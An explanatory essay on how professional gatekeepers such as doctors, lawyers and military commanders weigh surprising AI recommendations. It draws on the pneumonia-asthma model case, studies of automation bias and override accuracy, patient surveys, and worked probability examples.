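# How doctors, lawyers and military officers judge counterintuitive AI recommendations

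## What does a professional gatekeeper do with an AI recommendation?

A decision-support system is software that recommends, ranks or predicts something and leaves the formal decision to a person. A hospital might use one to estimate a patient's risk of dying from an infection, a court to estimate how dangerous a defendant would be on bail, and a military headquarters to identify a wanted person in surveillance footage. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) gives the usual definition, which is that such software helps with decisions for which people broadly agree on the method but still need some human judgement.

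Professionals often judge AI recommendations on behalf of someone else. A doctor, lawyer or officer who decides whether a recommendation goes any further is a professional gatekeeper, and the patient, client or subordinate who receives it or acts on it is the end user. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) describes physicians in this position as buffers between AI recommendations and more vulnerable people.

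Regulators count on the buffer. Under the human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as of July 2026, the supplier of a high-risk system has to put its human overseers in a position to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation. In the United States, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), clinical software can escape regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it lets the clinician review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on the software. (Software that analyses a medical image stays a device whatever it shows the clinician.)

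### From the software to the end user

Suppose a man comes to a hospital with pneumonia. His doctor enters his age, pulse, blood results and medical history into a program, which estimates that his risk of death is low. That hospital treats low-risk patients at home, but the doctor thinks he looks sicker than the estimate suggests. She can accept the recommendation and send him home with antibiotics. She can change it, for example by sending him home and having a nurse phone the next morning. She can verify it, which requires evidence that did not come from the program, such as another chest X-ray or a few hours of observation. She can refer the question to a lung specialist. Or she can override the program and admit him.

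The doctor must be able to give her patient reasons for whichever option she picks, and he can refuse it. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) work through a similar scenario in *Interpretable to Whom?* and report that they could not quite settle who makes the decision. The doctor chooses among the options and answers to the medical authorities for her choice, but the patient ultimately decides on his own treatment.

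A lawyer might have a client who wants to get out of a lease early. A research tool returns the answer that she can, under a clause the lawyer has always read as protecting only the landlord, and it cites two court decisions. The lawyer has the same range of options as the doctor but a different kind of check, because he can look up the decisions to see whether they exist and support the point. If they don't exist, the tool has produced a hallucination, which is fluent output that states something false or cites something that doesn't exist. He can then advise the client to give notice, advise her to negotiate first and keep the clause in reserve, ask a property specialist, or drop the idea.

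Neither of the two accounts just mentioned covers what this lawyer needs, although a lawyer who uses AI advice on behalf of a client is a gatekeeper in the same sense as the doctor. In the bail scenario of Tomsett and colleagues, the judge consults the software, and the defendant's lawyers appear only on appeal, to scrutinise the decision. Mansi and colleagues likewise treat lawyers as people who represent somebody in a dispute about an AI system, often without the access they would need to audit it.

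An officer may have less direct contact with the software than a doctor or lawyer does. Tomsett and colleagues imagine a mission to kill or capture someone, in which a system helps to find and recognise the target. Military analysts operate the system and pass its results to the mission commander, who decides whether to give the order to engage. A tribunal may examine that order afterwards. The commander can accept the identification, change the plan (follow a vehicle instead of firing on it), ask for a human observer to confirm the identification, pass the decision up the chain of command, or reject the identification. But the commander may see only an analyst's summary, and can't weigh any doubts the analyst left out of it.

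### The person who uses the output and the person it affects

In all these stories, one person uses the output and someone else is affected by the result. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make the grounds for a system's output understandable, have often made this distinction. Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *TED*, separate the people who use a recommendation to make a decision from the people it affects, and add regulators and system builders. Their terms can be confusing, because they call the physician an "end user" and the patient an "affected user". *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) cites Langer and colleagues' division into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Tomsett and colleagues divide users further into operators, who handle the system, and executors, who make the decision. In these terms, the military analyst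 is an operator and the commander is an executor.

The end user is often also the person affected. This is true of a patient and of a legal client, although a client's lease also affects the landlord. In the military case they are different people, since the subordinate receives the order and the target bears the consequences. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the target would like to know how to avoid being recognised.

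Hind and colleagues say that a physician wants reasons in medical terms and has less patience for a complex explanation than a system builder would, while a patient wants to know in plain words whether he was treated fairly and what could change the result. Mansi and colleagues add that the physician may need to know how accepting or rejecting the output affects her liability, and that the patient needs enough information to contest a decision, often including information about his rights. An explanation that serves the doctor well can therefore be useless to the patient. Tomsett and colleagues call what the system provides an explanation and what a person understands from it an interpretation.

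These groupings come from argument and imagined scenarios, not from watching doctors or patients at work, so they are more useful for identifying who is involved than for showing what people actually use. One aim stated by Hind and colleagues, that an explanation should increase trust in the decision, also looks wrong for a gatekeeper. That aim is fine if the decision is good, but if it is bad, she needs something that lowers her trust, and an argument written to reassure her won't do that. Rosenfeld and Richardson use the word "justification" for an argument that an output is correct, even if the argument has no connection to how the software arrived at that output.

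### When the advice makes no sense

A counterintuitive recommendation is advice that the gatekeeper would not have reached alone and cannot at first see a reason for. The definition describes the gatekeeper's state of mind and leaves open whether the advice is any good. At least three different situations can produce the same surprise:

1. The system is wrong. It may have latched on to something irrelevant that happened to go along with the right answer in its training data. Rosenfeld and Richardson mention text classifiers that scored well because they relied on the headings of documents and ignored the content.
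2. The system is right, for a reason that the expert does not know. People who try to spot deceptive writing do little better than chance, according to Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, so a program that does much better must be using cues that people miss, and some of its verdicts will look baffling.
3. The system is right about its own target, but its target is not what the end user needs. Here the prediction can be perfectly accurate and the advice that someone draws from it still harmful.

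The gatekeeper should reject a wrong output and accept a correct one, even if it looks strange. If the model was built to predict the wrong thing, she should believe the prediction but refuse to act on it, even though that is uncomfortable.

Whether a counterintuitive recommendation can be useful depends on the task. Lai and colleagues distinguish software that emulates human judgement from software that discovers patterns in the world. Deciding whether a heart rate is abnormal by existing standards is emulation. Doctors set the standard, so an output that baffles every doctor is almost certainly a mistake. Choosing the best treatment for a cancer patient is discovery, because the answer depends on biology and doctors don't know it in advance. Software can improve on doctors' judgement only in discovery tasks, but Lai and colleagues warn that people struggle to tell valid counterintuitive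 patterns from spurious ones in these tasks.

### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as good news

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of an accurate prediction with the wrong target. A project in the mid-1990s tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's probability of death. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where their care is cheaper and safer.

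Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But nobody could follow how a neural network got from input to output. The team was also trying out a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

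Even a layperson would find that suspicious, and the team took it to the project's doctors. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the doctors thought the pattern was probably true. Because asthma is a serious risk factor, people who have it pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, and doctors admit them at once, often straight to intensive care. All this works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients.

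The data therefore contained one quantity and the hospital needed another:

- what the model estimated: P(death | asthma, usual care)
- what the admission decision needs: P(death | asthma, sent home)

An invented example shows how an accurate prediction can lead to a harmful decision. If 25 in 100 asthmatic patients would die at home, but fast and intensive care cuts this to 5, and 11 in 100 of the other patients die, any competent learning method trained on the records will rate asthma as protective. That prediction is accurate only while asthmatic patients keep getting intensive care. A doctor who relies on it to send an asthmatic patient home raises that patient's risk of death from 5 in 100 to 25 in 100.

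To see this, a doctor had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, as any doctor does. She also had to know how hospitals had treated the asthmatic patients in the training data, and that the model counted deaths after that treatment. And she had to keep in mind what the score was for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care could rightly use the same prediction.

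The FDA's guidance would give her some of this. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that a supplier state the software's intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how it developed and validated the algorithm. With this information and an hour to think, a doctor might work out the asthma problem herself, but she may not have an hour. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can really review the basis of a recommendation.

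The team could have repaired the asthma error in the neural networks, but abandoned them because it could not tell what other errors they contained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe because they got aggressive treatment. The team used logistic regression instead, which had picked up the same asthma pattern but let them correct it by changing one number. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues ran a newer kind of model on 14,199 of the patients. It adds up separate scores for each factor and for a few pairs of factors, and a person can inspect each score. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843). It showed the asthma effect again, and it also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering risk, two patterns the original project had missed.

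Other odd patterns in that model are harder to explain. Predicted risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that changes in activity and insurance at retirement might explain the first jump. The second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an artefact of the model. The researchers don't know which, and a doctor looking at one 86-year-old's score would have even less information to judge by.

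No patient came to harm, because the team never used the networks on patients, although the story gets retold as a near miss. The evidence that the networks had the asthma pattern is strong but indirect, since it comes from a cruder method that found the pattern in the same kind of data. The doctors' explanation of why asthmatic patients survived is expert opinion that nobody tested by experiment. The people who caught the problem were a project team at a meeting, with a readable rule in front of them and no patient waiting, so they weren't gatekeepers in the ordinary sense. And because the example concerns surprising advice that deserved rejection, it can't be used to estimate how often a surprising score deserves to be believed.

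### Trusting too much, trusting too little

Researchers call one gatekeeper error automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when available evidence shows that it is wrong. A doctor shows this bias if she knows her patient has severe asthma and hears him struggling for breath, but discharges him after reading "low risk". The EU's AI Act names automation bias and calls for overseers to remain aware of it.

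The same article, in the European Commission's text, has no matching line about algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice more readily than equally good human advice. For example, a doctor might accept an unusual drug dose from a colleague but refuse the same dose from a program with an equally good record, which can also harm the patient.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) defines as accepting AI advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. A doctor relies on the program appropriately if she discharges an otherwise healthy thirty-year-old whom it correctly scores as low risk, and admits an asthmatic patient whom it wrongly scores as low risk.

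An observer can't identify any of these from a single decision. An override might reflect good judgement, aversion or luck. To tell which, the observer needs to know the right answer and how the same doctor treats advice from people. The right answer can itself be hard to determine. A researcher who graded the doctor against the deaths recorded in the pneumonia data would find that most patients like her asthmatic patient had survived, and would mark her override as a mistake.

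## Why should the gatekeeper understand a recommendation before passing it on?

"Understanding a recommendation" can mean at least three things. A doctor might understand how the system works, including what data it learned from, what it predicts and roughly how it makes that prediction. She might understand why it gave this output for this patient, for example that his asthma lowered his pneumonia score. Or she might know whether independent evidence supports the output.

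The gatekeeper can have one of these without the others. Once the lawyer in the lease example has verified the two court decisions, he has good reason to accept the recommendation, even if he has no idea how the tool found them. The doctor who learns that asthma lowered her patient's score knows why the tool gave that score, but it would still be a mistake to send him home. Even an engineer who can see every calculation in a neural network may be unable to explain why it produced a particular result. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, attributes this to the large number of calculations and the difficulty of interpreting each one on its own.

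There are four arguments that the gatekeeper should understand a recommendation before passing it on, and they don't all require the same kind of understanding.

### Does the advice fit this case?

An accuracy figure is an average, so a doctor who knows that a program is right about 95 patients in 100 still can't tell whether her patient is one of the other five. She may know things about him that the program may not have taken into account, such as that he lives alone or stopped taking his tablets last week. Before she adjusts the recommendation for these facts, she needs to know whether the program has already used them, or she could count them twice.

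So she needs to know a little about how the system works, mainly its inputs, what it predicts and the kind of patients it was trained on. Knowing why it gave this output also helps, because it gives her something specific to question. But independent evidence can show whether the output is right even if she knows neither. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software misclassified the full moon as an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. A driver could see the mistake by looking up, without knowing anything about the software.

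This argument's weak point is its assumption that the gatekeeper can distinguish advice that is wrong for the case from advice she doesn't understand. Suppose each choice is yes or no, and a program gets 95 of 100 recommendations right. If a doctor overrides ten of them and catches two of the five errors, she also replaces eight correct answers with wrong ones, and the total right falls to 89. Her overrides improve the total only if more than half of them are right. This is a real worry with counterintuitive advice, because "this is wrong for him" and "I don't get this" can feel the same.

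### What the end user is owed

A patient who agrees to an operation acts on someone else's judgement and lives with the result. Several philosophers, whose arguments Buijsman collects, think people in this position are entitled to the reasons for that judgement, whether or not the reasons improve the result. Vredenburgh (2022) starts from a right to informed self-advocacy and argues that people need to know the rules others apply to them, both to pursue their own goals and to get mistakes corrected. Chan (2023) argues that a doctor who respects her patient's dignity and autonomy must be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment.

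*Patients want a say over AI in their care*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 81% of American adults said it is very or extremely important that a provider tell them when AI is used to make a diagnosis, and 63% said they want more say over how AI is used in their care. But telling patients that AI was used doesn't give them the reasons for a recommendation.

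To consent, the patient needs to know what is wrong with him, what the options are and what each is likely to do to him. "In trials, people with your condition lived longer on this drug" is a good reason, even though it doesn't explain how the drug works or how the software came to suggest it. The client with the lease needs a clause and some court decisions to point to when her landlord objects. A subordinate ordered to fire, and a tribunal that later examines the order, need the facts that justified it, such as what a human observer saw. The gatekeeper can get all these reasons for the decision from independent evidence.

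When the output is the only basis for a decision, the doctor needs to know why the system gave it. "The program scored you as low risk, and it's usually right" may give the patient a reason to believe the score, but he can't do much with it. Buijsman points out that someone can accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning, but only if he knows what the reasoning was. Mansi and colleagues warn, however, that companies have good reason to build explanations for the people who use a system, and much less reason to build ones that help the people affected to challenge it.

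### When nobody stands in between

Most patients can't read an X-ray, and most clients can't tell whether a court decision supports the point it is cited for. On this argument, the gatekeeper has to check the recommendation because she is the last person who can. One way to test the argument is to look at people who have no gatekeeper.

Lou and Shin (2026) report in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that 27% of US federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 involved at least one person without a lawyer, as do about three-quarters of the twenty million or so civil cases that state courts receive each year. Some of these people now use chatbots, and judges have begun to receive filings from them that cite invented cases.

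A lawyer who uses AI for a client picks the legally relevant facts out of the client's story, turns them into a proper question, and then checks the answer. A litigant without a lawyer has to do all of this alone. Lou and Shin argue that people without training tend to bury or omit the facts that matter, and are then badly placed to notice a wrong answer, especially one that agrees with what they already believed about the law. They would therefore be more likely than a lawyer to get a wrong answer and less likely to notice it.

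That is plausible, but Lou and Shin argue for it without measuring it. Their experiment covers only the question-asking half. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from a set of law exams and added either a typing error every two, three or four words or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery. They then gave the questions to three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini). Accuracy generally fell, though not always steadily, and the ranking of the models changed. No litigants took part, the models were well behind the best of 2026, and the sentences about scenery don't resemble what a frightened tenant would write. Lou and Shin say that they don't seek to draw substantive conclusions from the experiment.

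Medicine has a similar group. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, estimate that about 14 million American adults have skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider after using AI, although only 4% of those who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy. Their figures don't show how many of the skipped visits mattered.

An end user in this position needs the gatekeeper to verify the answer, which the gatekeeper can do without knowing how the system works or why it produced that answer. A lawyer who forwards the tool's answer unchecked leaves her client no better off than the litigant with a chatbot, and possibly worse off, because the client thinks someone has checked it.

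Patients do seem to care a great deal about having someone there. In the West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 American adults, which Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reported in November, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. The answers on specific tasks followed the same pattern:

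| Task | AI decides, doctor can override | Doctor decides, AI assists | No doctor involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing medical images | 53% | 52% | 13% |
| Choosing medication | 49% | 45% | 11% |

It made little difference to these patients whether the AI or the doctor took the lead, so long as the doctor could step in.

Thompson also reports a "20-percentage-point gap" between patients and doctors, but the two percentages measure different things. The gap is between the share of patients who are comfortable with AI deciding under a doctor's override and the share of doctors, only 36%, who thought that most of their patients would be.

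Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), which used different questions, found less favorable attitudes. Of 3,488 adults, 3% were open to AI making a diagnosis on its own, 47% were open to it if a human did a final review, and 41% were not open to it at all. The questions in both surveys covered whether a doctor could step in or review the result, but not whether she would understand what she was reviewing. A doctor who can override the AI but has no basis for deciding when to do so may offer less protection than respondents imagine.

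### How experts keep their clients' trust

Professionals also have their own reasons to understand a recommendation. Clients follow advice from people they regard as experts, and a professional who can't make sense of what she passes on may stop looking like one. In *'Let Me Explain'*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) studied this in three companies where management had handed a decision to predictive AI and left the experts to explain the results. Each author observed one company and interviewed people there. The experts couldn't easily overrule the system, so they had less power than a gatekeeper normally has, and none of them worked in medicine, law or the armed forces.

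| Company | Who explained what to whom | Fieldwork |
|---|---|---|
| German bank | Loan consultants explained loan decisions to customers | 2019–2025, about 31 days of observation, 70 interviews and conversations |
| Plant-breeding company | Seed sorters explained the sorting of seeds to supply chain managers | 2021–2023, about 170 days, 23 interviews |
| Consumer-goods company | Recruiters explained the choice of candidates to senior managers | 2018–2022, about 180 days, 46 interviews and conversations in the text (56 in the article's own breakdown) |

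The bank's consultants received a page of reasons with each rejected loan, but the reasons often baffled them. One couldn't see how a person with an above-average income and no debts could fail because of an "unstable financial situation". So the consultants kept the page to themselves and gave customers familiar-sounding reasons, such as a new income threshold due to inflation. "How should the customer know?" one of them said. In one meeting, a consultant insisted that a customer must have a bad entry in his credit history, although the customer said he had no outstanding debts. Customers seldom argued, but one talked of trying a competitor. The consultants usually met a customer only once, so they rarely found out that an explanation had failed.

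The seed sorters also started out by blaming poor batches on colour or size, even when that wasn't the system's reason. But they dealt with the same managers all the time, who complained that "colour" didn't help them decide which country to send a batch to. The sorters began to study the machine's images, ran small projects to see which features went with good growth in the field, and showed the managers what they had found. The managers came to rely on them more, for instance to answer buyers' complaints. This is the only one of the three companies with any evidence that a surprising output was right. One sorter, who said "the model does it much better than I do", described disagreeing with the machine and then hearing from buyers that the seed was good.

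The recruiters had never had much standing with senior managers, and they welcomed the system. They put its scores on their slides, although one admitted having no idea why the system had chosen the personality traits it displayed. The scores impressed the managers until they started asking whether a 59 was good or bad. The recruiters then spent four months with the developers on a new report that compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees and suggested interview questions. The managers used it, and the recruiters found them easier to convince.

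Mayer and colleagues conclude that experts strengthened their authority where they could learn what their clients needed and adapt their explanations. Their observations fit this conclusion, but they saw each combination of circumstances in only one company. In addition, the seed sorters' and recruiters' clients were colleagues, who couldn't take their business elsewhere as a bank customer can.

The study gives weaker support to the idea that experts must understand the output, because the recruiters gained influence without understanding the system's choices. Authority depends on the client feeling that the decision makes sense, and an invented reason can create that feeling, at least for a while. This argument alone therefore gives a professional a motive to explain the decision, whether or not the explanation is true. To explain it truthfully, she needs some idea of why the system gave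 its output and independent evidence that the idea is right, which is roughly what the seed sorters ended up with.

### The case for accuracy alone

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and patients were right to take it. In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London used such cases to argue against requiring explanations from AI. As Buijsman summarises the argument, medicine often lacks a theory of why its treatments work and people explain their own decisions imperfectly, so it would be odd to hold software to a higher standard. Doing so would also cause harm. If an opaque system finds 95 of every 100 cancers and an explainable one finds 90, a hospital that picks the explainable one will miss five more cancers in every 100.

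Convincing explanations in medicine have often been wrong, which strengthens the argument. Doctors had elaborate theories about why bloodletting worked. Clinical trials are valuable because they show whether a treatment works even when the theory behind it is wrong.

Others have developed this position. Durán and Jongsma (2021), whom Buijsman also discusses, hold that a doctor can justifiably trust a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system without seeing inside it. They require more of a reliable system than a good test score. A program that claimed to detect criminals from their faces would not count as reliable, because experts know that faces are no guide to criminality. Krishnan (2020) answers the worry about hidden discrimination by pointing out that researchers can find it in the pattern of a system's results without explaining any single result. Patients may be sympathetic too. *Survey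 Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2026) reports that accuracy mattered more to people than any other attribute of a medical AI system, although a clinician's presence still made them 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug trial measures what the drug does to people, by comparing patients who got it with patients who didn't. An accuracy score usually compares predictions with records. The pneumonia networks were the most accurate models their team had, but a hospital that acted on them could have killed asthmatic patients. Accuracy can stand in for understanding only if someone has tested what happens to patients when doctors follow the advice, which is much more demanding than the usual test.

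London also limited his claim to fields where people don't know the underlying causes. Law isn't one of those fields. A legal answer is correct because of the statutes and decisions behind it, so a lawyer has to give a judge those grounds and can't just say that her software is right 95% of the time.

### What remains if the system is very accurate

Buijsman's main reply to London is that some of a system's accuracy can be lost before it reaches patients, because a person decides what to do with its advice. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), people were paid to judge correctly whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. They did no better with the advice because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements, mostly rejecting good advice. Dell'Acqua (2022) found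 the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters, who did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they stopped making an effort.

Neither experiment involved doctors, lawyers or officers. They do show that some of an AI's accuracy can be lost when a person passes on its recommendations, but someone who agrees with London could reply that the hospital should take that person out of the process. Buijsman thinks good explanations would help instead, though he acknowledges that most existing kinds have made little difference in experiments. He also argues that people need explanations to contest individual decisions and to fix a system's faults over time.

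He concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final results despite these problems, no argument based on results remains against it. If a system gave wrong advice once in a thousand cases and doctors used it well, there would be much less point in checking whether the advice fits the patient. An override would be far more likely to introduce an error than to remove one, unless the patient was unlike anyone in the tests. The patient's inability to check the advice would also matter less, provided somebody kept testing the system.

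The client would still have a claim to reasons even if the outcomes were identical. Buijsman holds that it would still matter whether people could influence those outcomes. A patient may prefer a shorter life at home to a longer one in hospital, and even an accurate prediction of survival doesn't determine which he should choose. The professional would also still need to keep her clients, and a bank customer can leave over a correct decision that nobody can explain to him.

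Buijsman proposes changing the point at which the AI comes in, so that the decision can be explained even though the system remains opaque. He describes a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests possibilities to consider and tests to narrow them down, instead of predicting whether the patient has it. The doctor can then explain her diagnosis entirely from the test results. In another example, a health insurer lets a program approve claims but sends the doubtful ones to an employee who decides without AI assistance, so that anyone whose claim is refused can ask a person why.

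Checking a recommendation is especially useful when it is counterintuitive. If a program suggests an illness that the doctor would never have thought of, she can order a blood test instead of having to believe or dismiss the suggestion. But checking requires a test that would settle the question and enough time to run it. An estimate of how long a patient will live can't be confirmed in advance, and a commander following a vehicle may have only minutes.

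## How much does an expert's surprise count against a recommendation?

A commander with only minutes to decide, or a doctor with no test that would settle the question, has to weigh the system's track record against a feeling that its advice is wrong, and part of that can be done with arithmetic.

Advice changes a decision only if it differs from what the expert would have done without it. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) bases its account of what advice is worth on this point. The benefit comes from advice that contradicts the expert, but so does most of the visible danger, because wrong advice can lead a doctor to abandon a right answer. A hospital that told its doctors to ignore every surprising recommendation would avoid that danger but lose the benefit of the system.

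### A worked example with two possible answers

The numbers in this example are invented. A doctor and a system each examine 100 X-rays and answer yes or no to whether a bone is broken. The system is right with probability a = 0.9 and the doctor with probability h = 0.8. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. The doctor decides on her answer before seeing the system's.

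| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 72 | 18 |
| System wrong | 8 | 2 |

With only two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 26 times. The system is right in 18 of those:

P(system right | they disagree) = a(1−h) / [a(1−h) + h(1−a)] = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

So the doctor's disagreement should lower her confidence in the system from 90% to 69%. The advice is still more likely right than wrong, and she should take it if she has no other evidence.

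The system's record gives odds of 9 to 1 that it is right, and the doctor's record gives odds of 4 to 1 that she is. Her disagreement divides the system's odds by four, leaving 9 to 4, or about a 69% chance that the system is right. If she were right 90% of the time, her disagreement would reduce the system's odds to even. If she were right 95% of the time, the system would have a 32% chance of being right, and she should normally keep her own answer.

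Real disagreements can follow this pattern fairly closely. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven experiments in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI answer and then made a final decision. In one experiment, clinicians judged the risk of bleeding from short colonoscopy videos with a simulated AI's help. By their counts, the AI was right in 83% of all judgements but in only 68% of those where it contradicted the clinician. The formula predicts 65% from the overall accuracy rates of the AI and the clinicians.

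### When the doctor's judgement improves on the system

In practice a doctor looks again and accepts some surprising advice but not all of it. Let s be the share of right surprising advice that she accepts, and f the share of wrong surprising advice that she accepts. A perfect judge would have s = 1 and f = 0. The accuracy of the final decisions is

ah + a(1−h)s + h(1−a)(1−f)

The terms are the cases where the expert and the AI were both right from the start, where the expert accepts a correction, and where she rightly keeps her own answer.

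With s = 0.8 and f = 0.4, the total is 72 + 14.4 + 4.8 = 91.2%, which is better than the system alone and much better than the doctor alone. These rates are similar to those in another of the seven experiments, where endoscopists using a real AI tool accepted about 77% of right contradictory advice and 36% of wrong. If s falls to 0.6 and f stays at 0.4, the result is 87.6%. This less receptive doctor can still somewhat tell good advice from bad, and she does better with the advice than without it, but the hospital would get more right answers by following the system every time.

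As in the earlier example of the 95% program, her check improves on the system alone only if more than half of her overrides are right. In symbols:

h(1−a)(1−f) > a(1−h)(1−s)

Each doctor makes 4.8 correct overrides per 100 X-rays, but the receptive doctor makes 3.6 wrong ones and the less receptive doctor makes 7.2. Campagner and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't require independent errors. If the AI is more accurate than the expert, and the expert never changes an answer they agree on, the pair is more accurate than the AI exactly when most of the overrides are correct. The last column of this table comes from their counts.

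| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI (simulated AI) | 80% | 76% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings (simulated AI) | 70% | 59% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk (simulated AI) | 83% | 73% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel lesions (simulated AI) | 81% | 78% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis (simulated AI) | 80% | 83% | 84% | 59% |
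| Spinal X-rays (real AI) | 78% | 79% | 88% | 83% |
| Colorectal lesions (real AI) | 73% | 77% | 80% | 79% |

The advice helped the clinicians in all seven experiments, but they beat the AI only in the three where they had started out slightly better than it. These results barely test the theorem, which follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The useful result is how often the clinicians' overrides were correct, though in five of the experiments even that depends on which mistakes the simulated AI made.

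In all four experiments in the top four rows, the clinicians rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them, so the problem was too many overrides. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts don't fit that explanation well.

As a system becomes more accurate, it gets harder for an expert to improve results by overriding it. Suppose the system's accuracy rises from 90% to 98% and the receptive doctor does not change. The system is now right in 92% of their disagreements. Final accuracy rises to 95.0%, but the system alone would reach 98%, so her check now lowers accuracy. In 1,000 cases she would make about 10 correct overrides and 39 wrong ones. To beat the system while still rejecting 60% of its wrong surprising advice, she would have to accept more than 95% of its correct surprising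 advice.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar result with a different model: if systems keep improving and people's use of them doesn't, the system alone eventually outperforms the person it assists. A hospital deciding whether to drop the human check at that point would have to consider more than accuracy.

### Unequal costs

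The arithmetic so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting wrong advice costs W and rejecting right advice costs R, the doctor's check is worth having when

h(1−a)(1−f) × W > a(1−h)(1−s) × R

With the 98% system, the doctor prevents 0.96 errors and causes 3.92 per 100 cases. Her check is still worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does more than about 4.1 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice.

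In medicine, that ratio depends on what the advice is. Suppose the pneumonia program recommends sending home a man whom the doctor would have admitted. He may die if she wrongly accepts, whereas wrongly refusing only keeps him in hospital for an unnecessary night. Almost anyone would put that ratio above 4.1. If the program instead recommends admitting a man she would have sent home, rejecting right advice is the mistake that may kill him, and her overrides do more harm than you would expect from the accuracy figures. A doctor's surprise should therefore count more against reassuring advice than against alarming advice, even if the system is equally accurate for both.

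### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

A system's positive and negative findings usually aren't equally accurate, especially when a condition is rare. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the people who have it and raise a false alarm for 1% of those who don't. Each is right about 99% of the time overall, but because healthy people are so numerous, a patient flagged by either one has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the AI raises the alarm and the doctor, judging independently, does not, the chance falls to about 2%. The simple formula, which uses only the 99% overall accuracy of each, would give 50%.

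Even at 2%, a cheap blood test can be worth ordering if the disease is deadly but treatable.

The doctor's reliability also varies from patient to patient. If she is only guessing (h = 0.5), the chance that the 90% system is right stays at 90% when she disagrees with it. If she is 99% reliable on this question, perhaps because she has seen something that the system has no record of, that chance falls to 8%. Campagner and colleagues call such situations "broken leg" cases, a term they take from the psychologist Paul Meehl, because a formula for predicting a man's movements can't allow for a leg he broke that morning.

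*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022), an earlier paper by Wolczynski and his co-authors, summarises research on how people treat contradictory advice. The more confident people are in their first answer, the less likely they are to accept the advice, whatever they think of the AI or its explanation, yet their confidence seldom matches their accuracy. To judge how much weight to give her surprise, a doctor would need a record of how her past disagreements with the system turned out, preferably separated by type of case.

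The system's reliability varies too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76. When it was wrong, people who saw its output adopted its answer more than half the time. Someone who judged those answers by the model's overall accuracy would have trusted them far too much.

### Mistakes that surprise nobody

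In the table, the doctor and the system are both wrong on two of the 100 X-rays. Because there are only two possible answers, they give the same wrong one, so the doctor has no reason to look again. Even a doctor who always judged surprising advice correctly would therefore reach only 98% accuracy. Agreement is still reassuring, because the shared answer is right in 72 of the 74 cases where they agree, or 97%.

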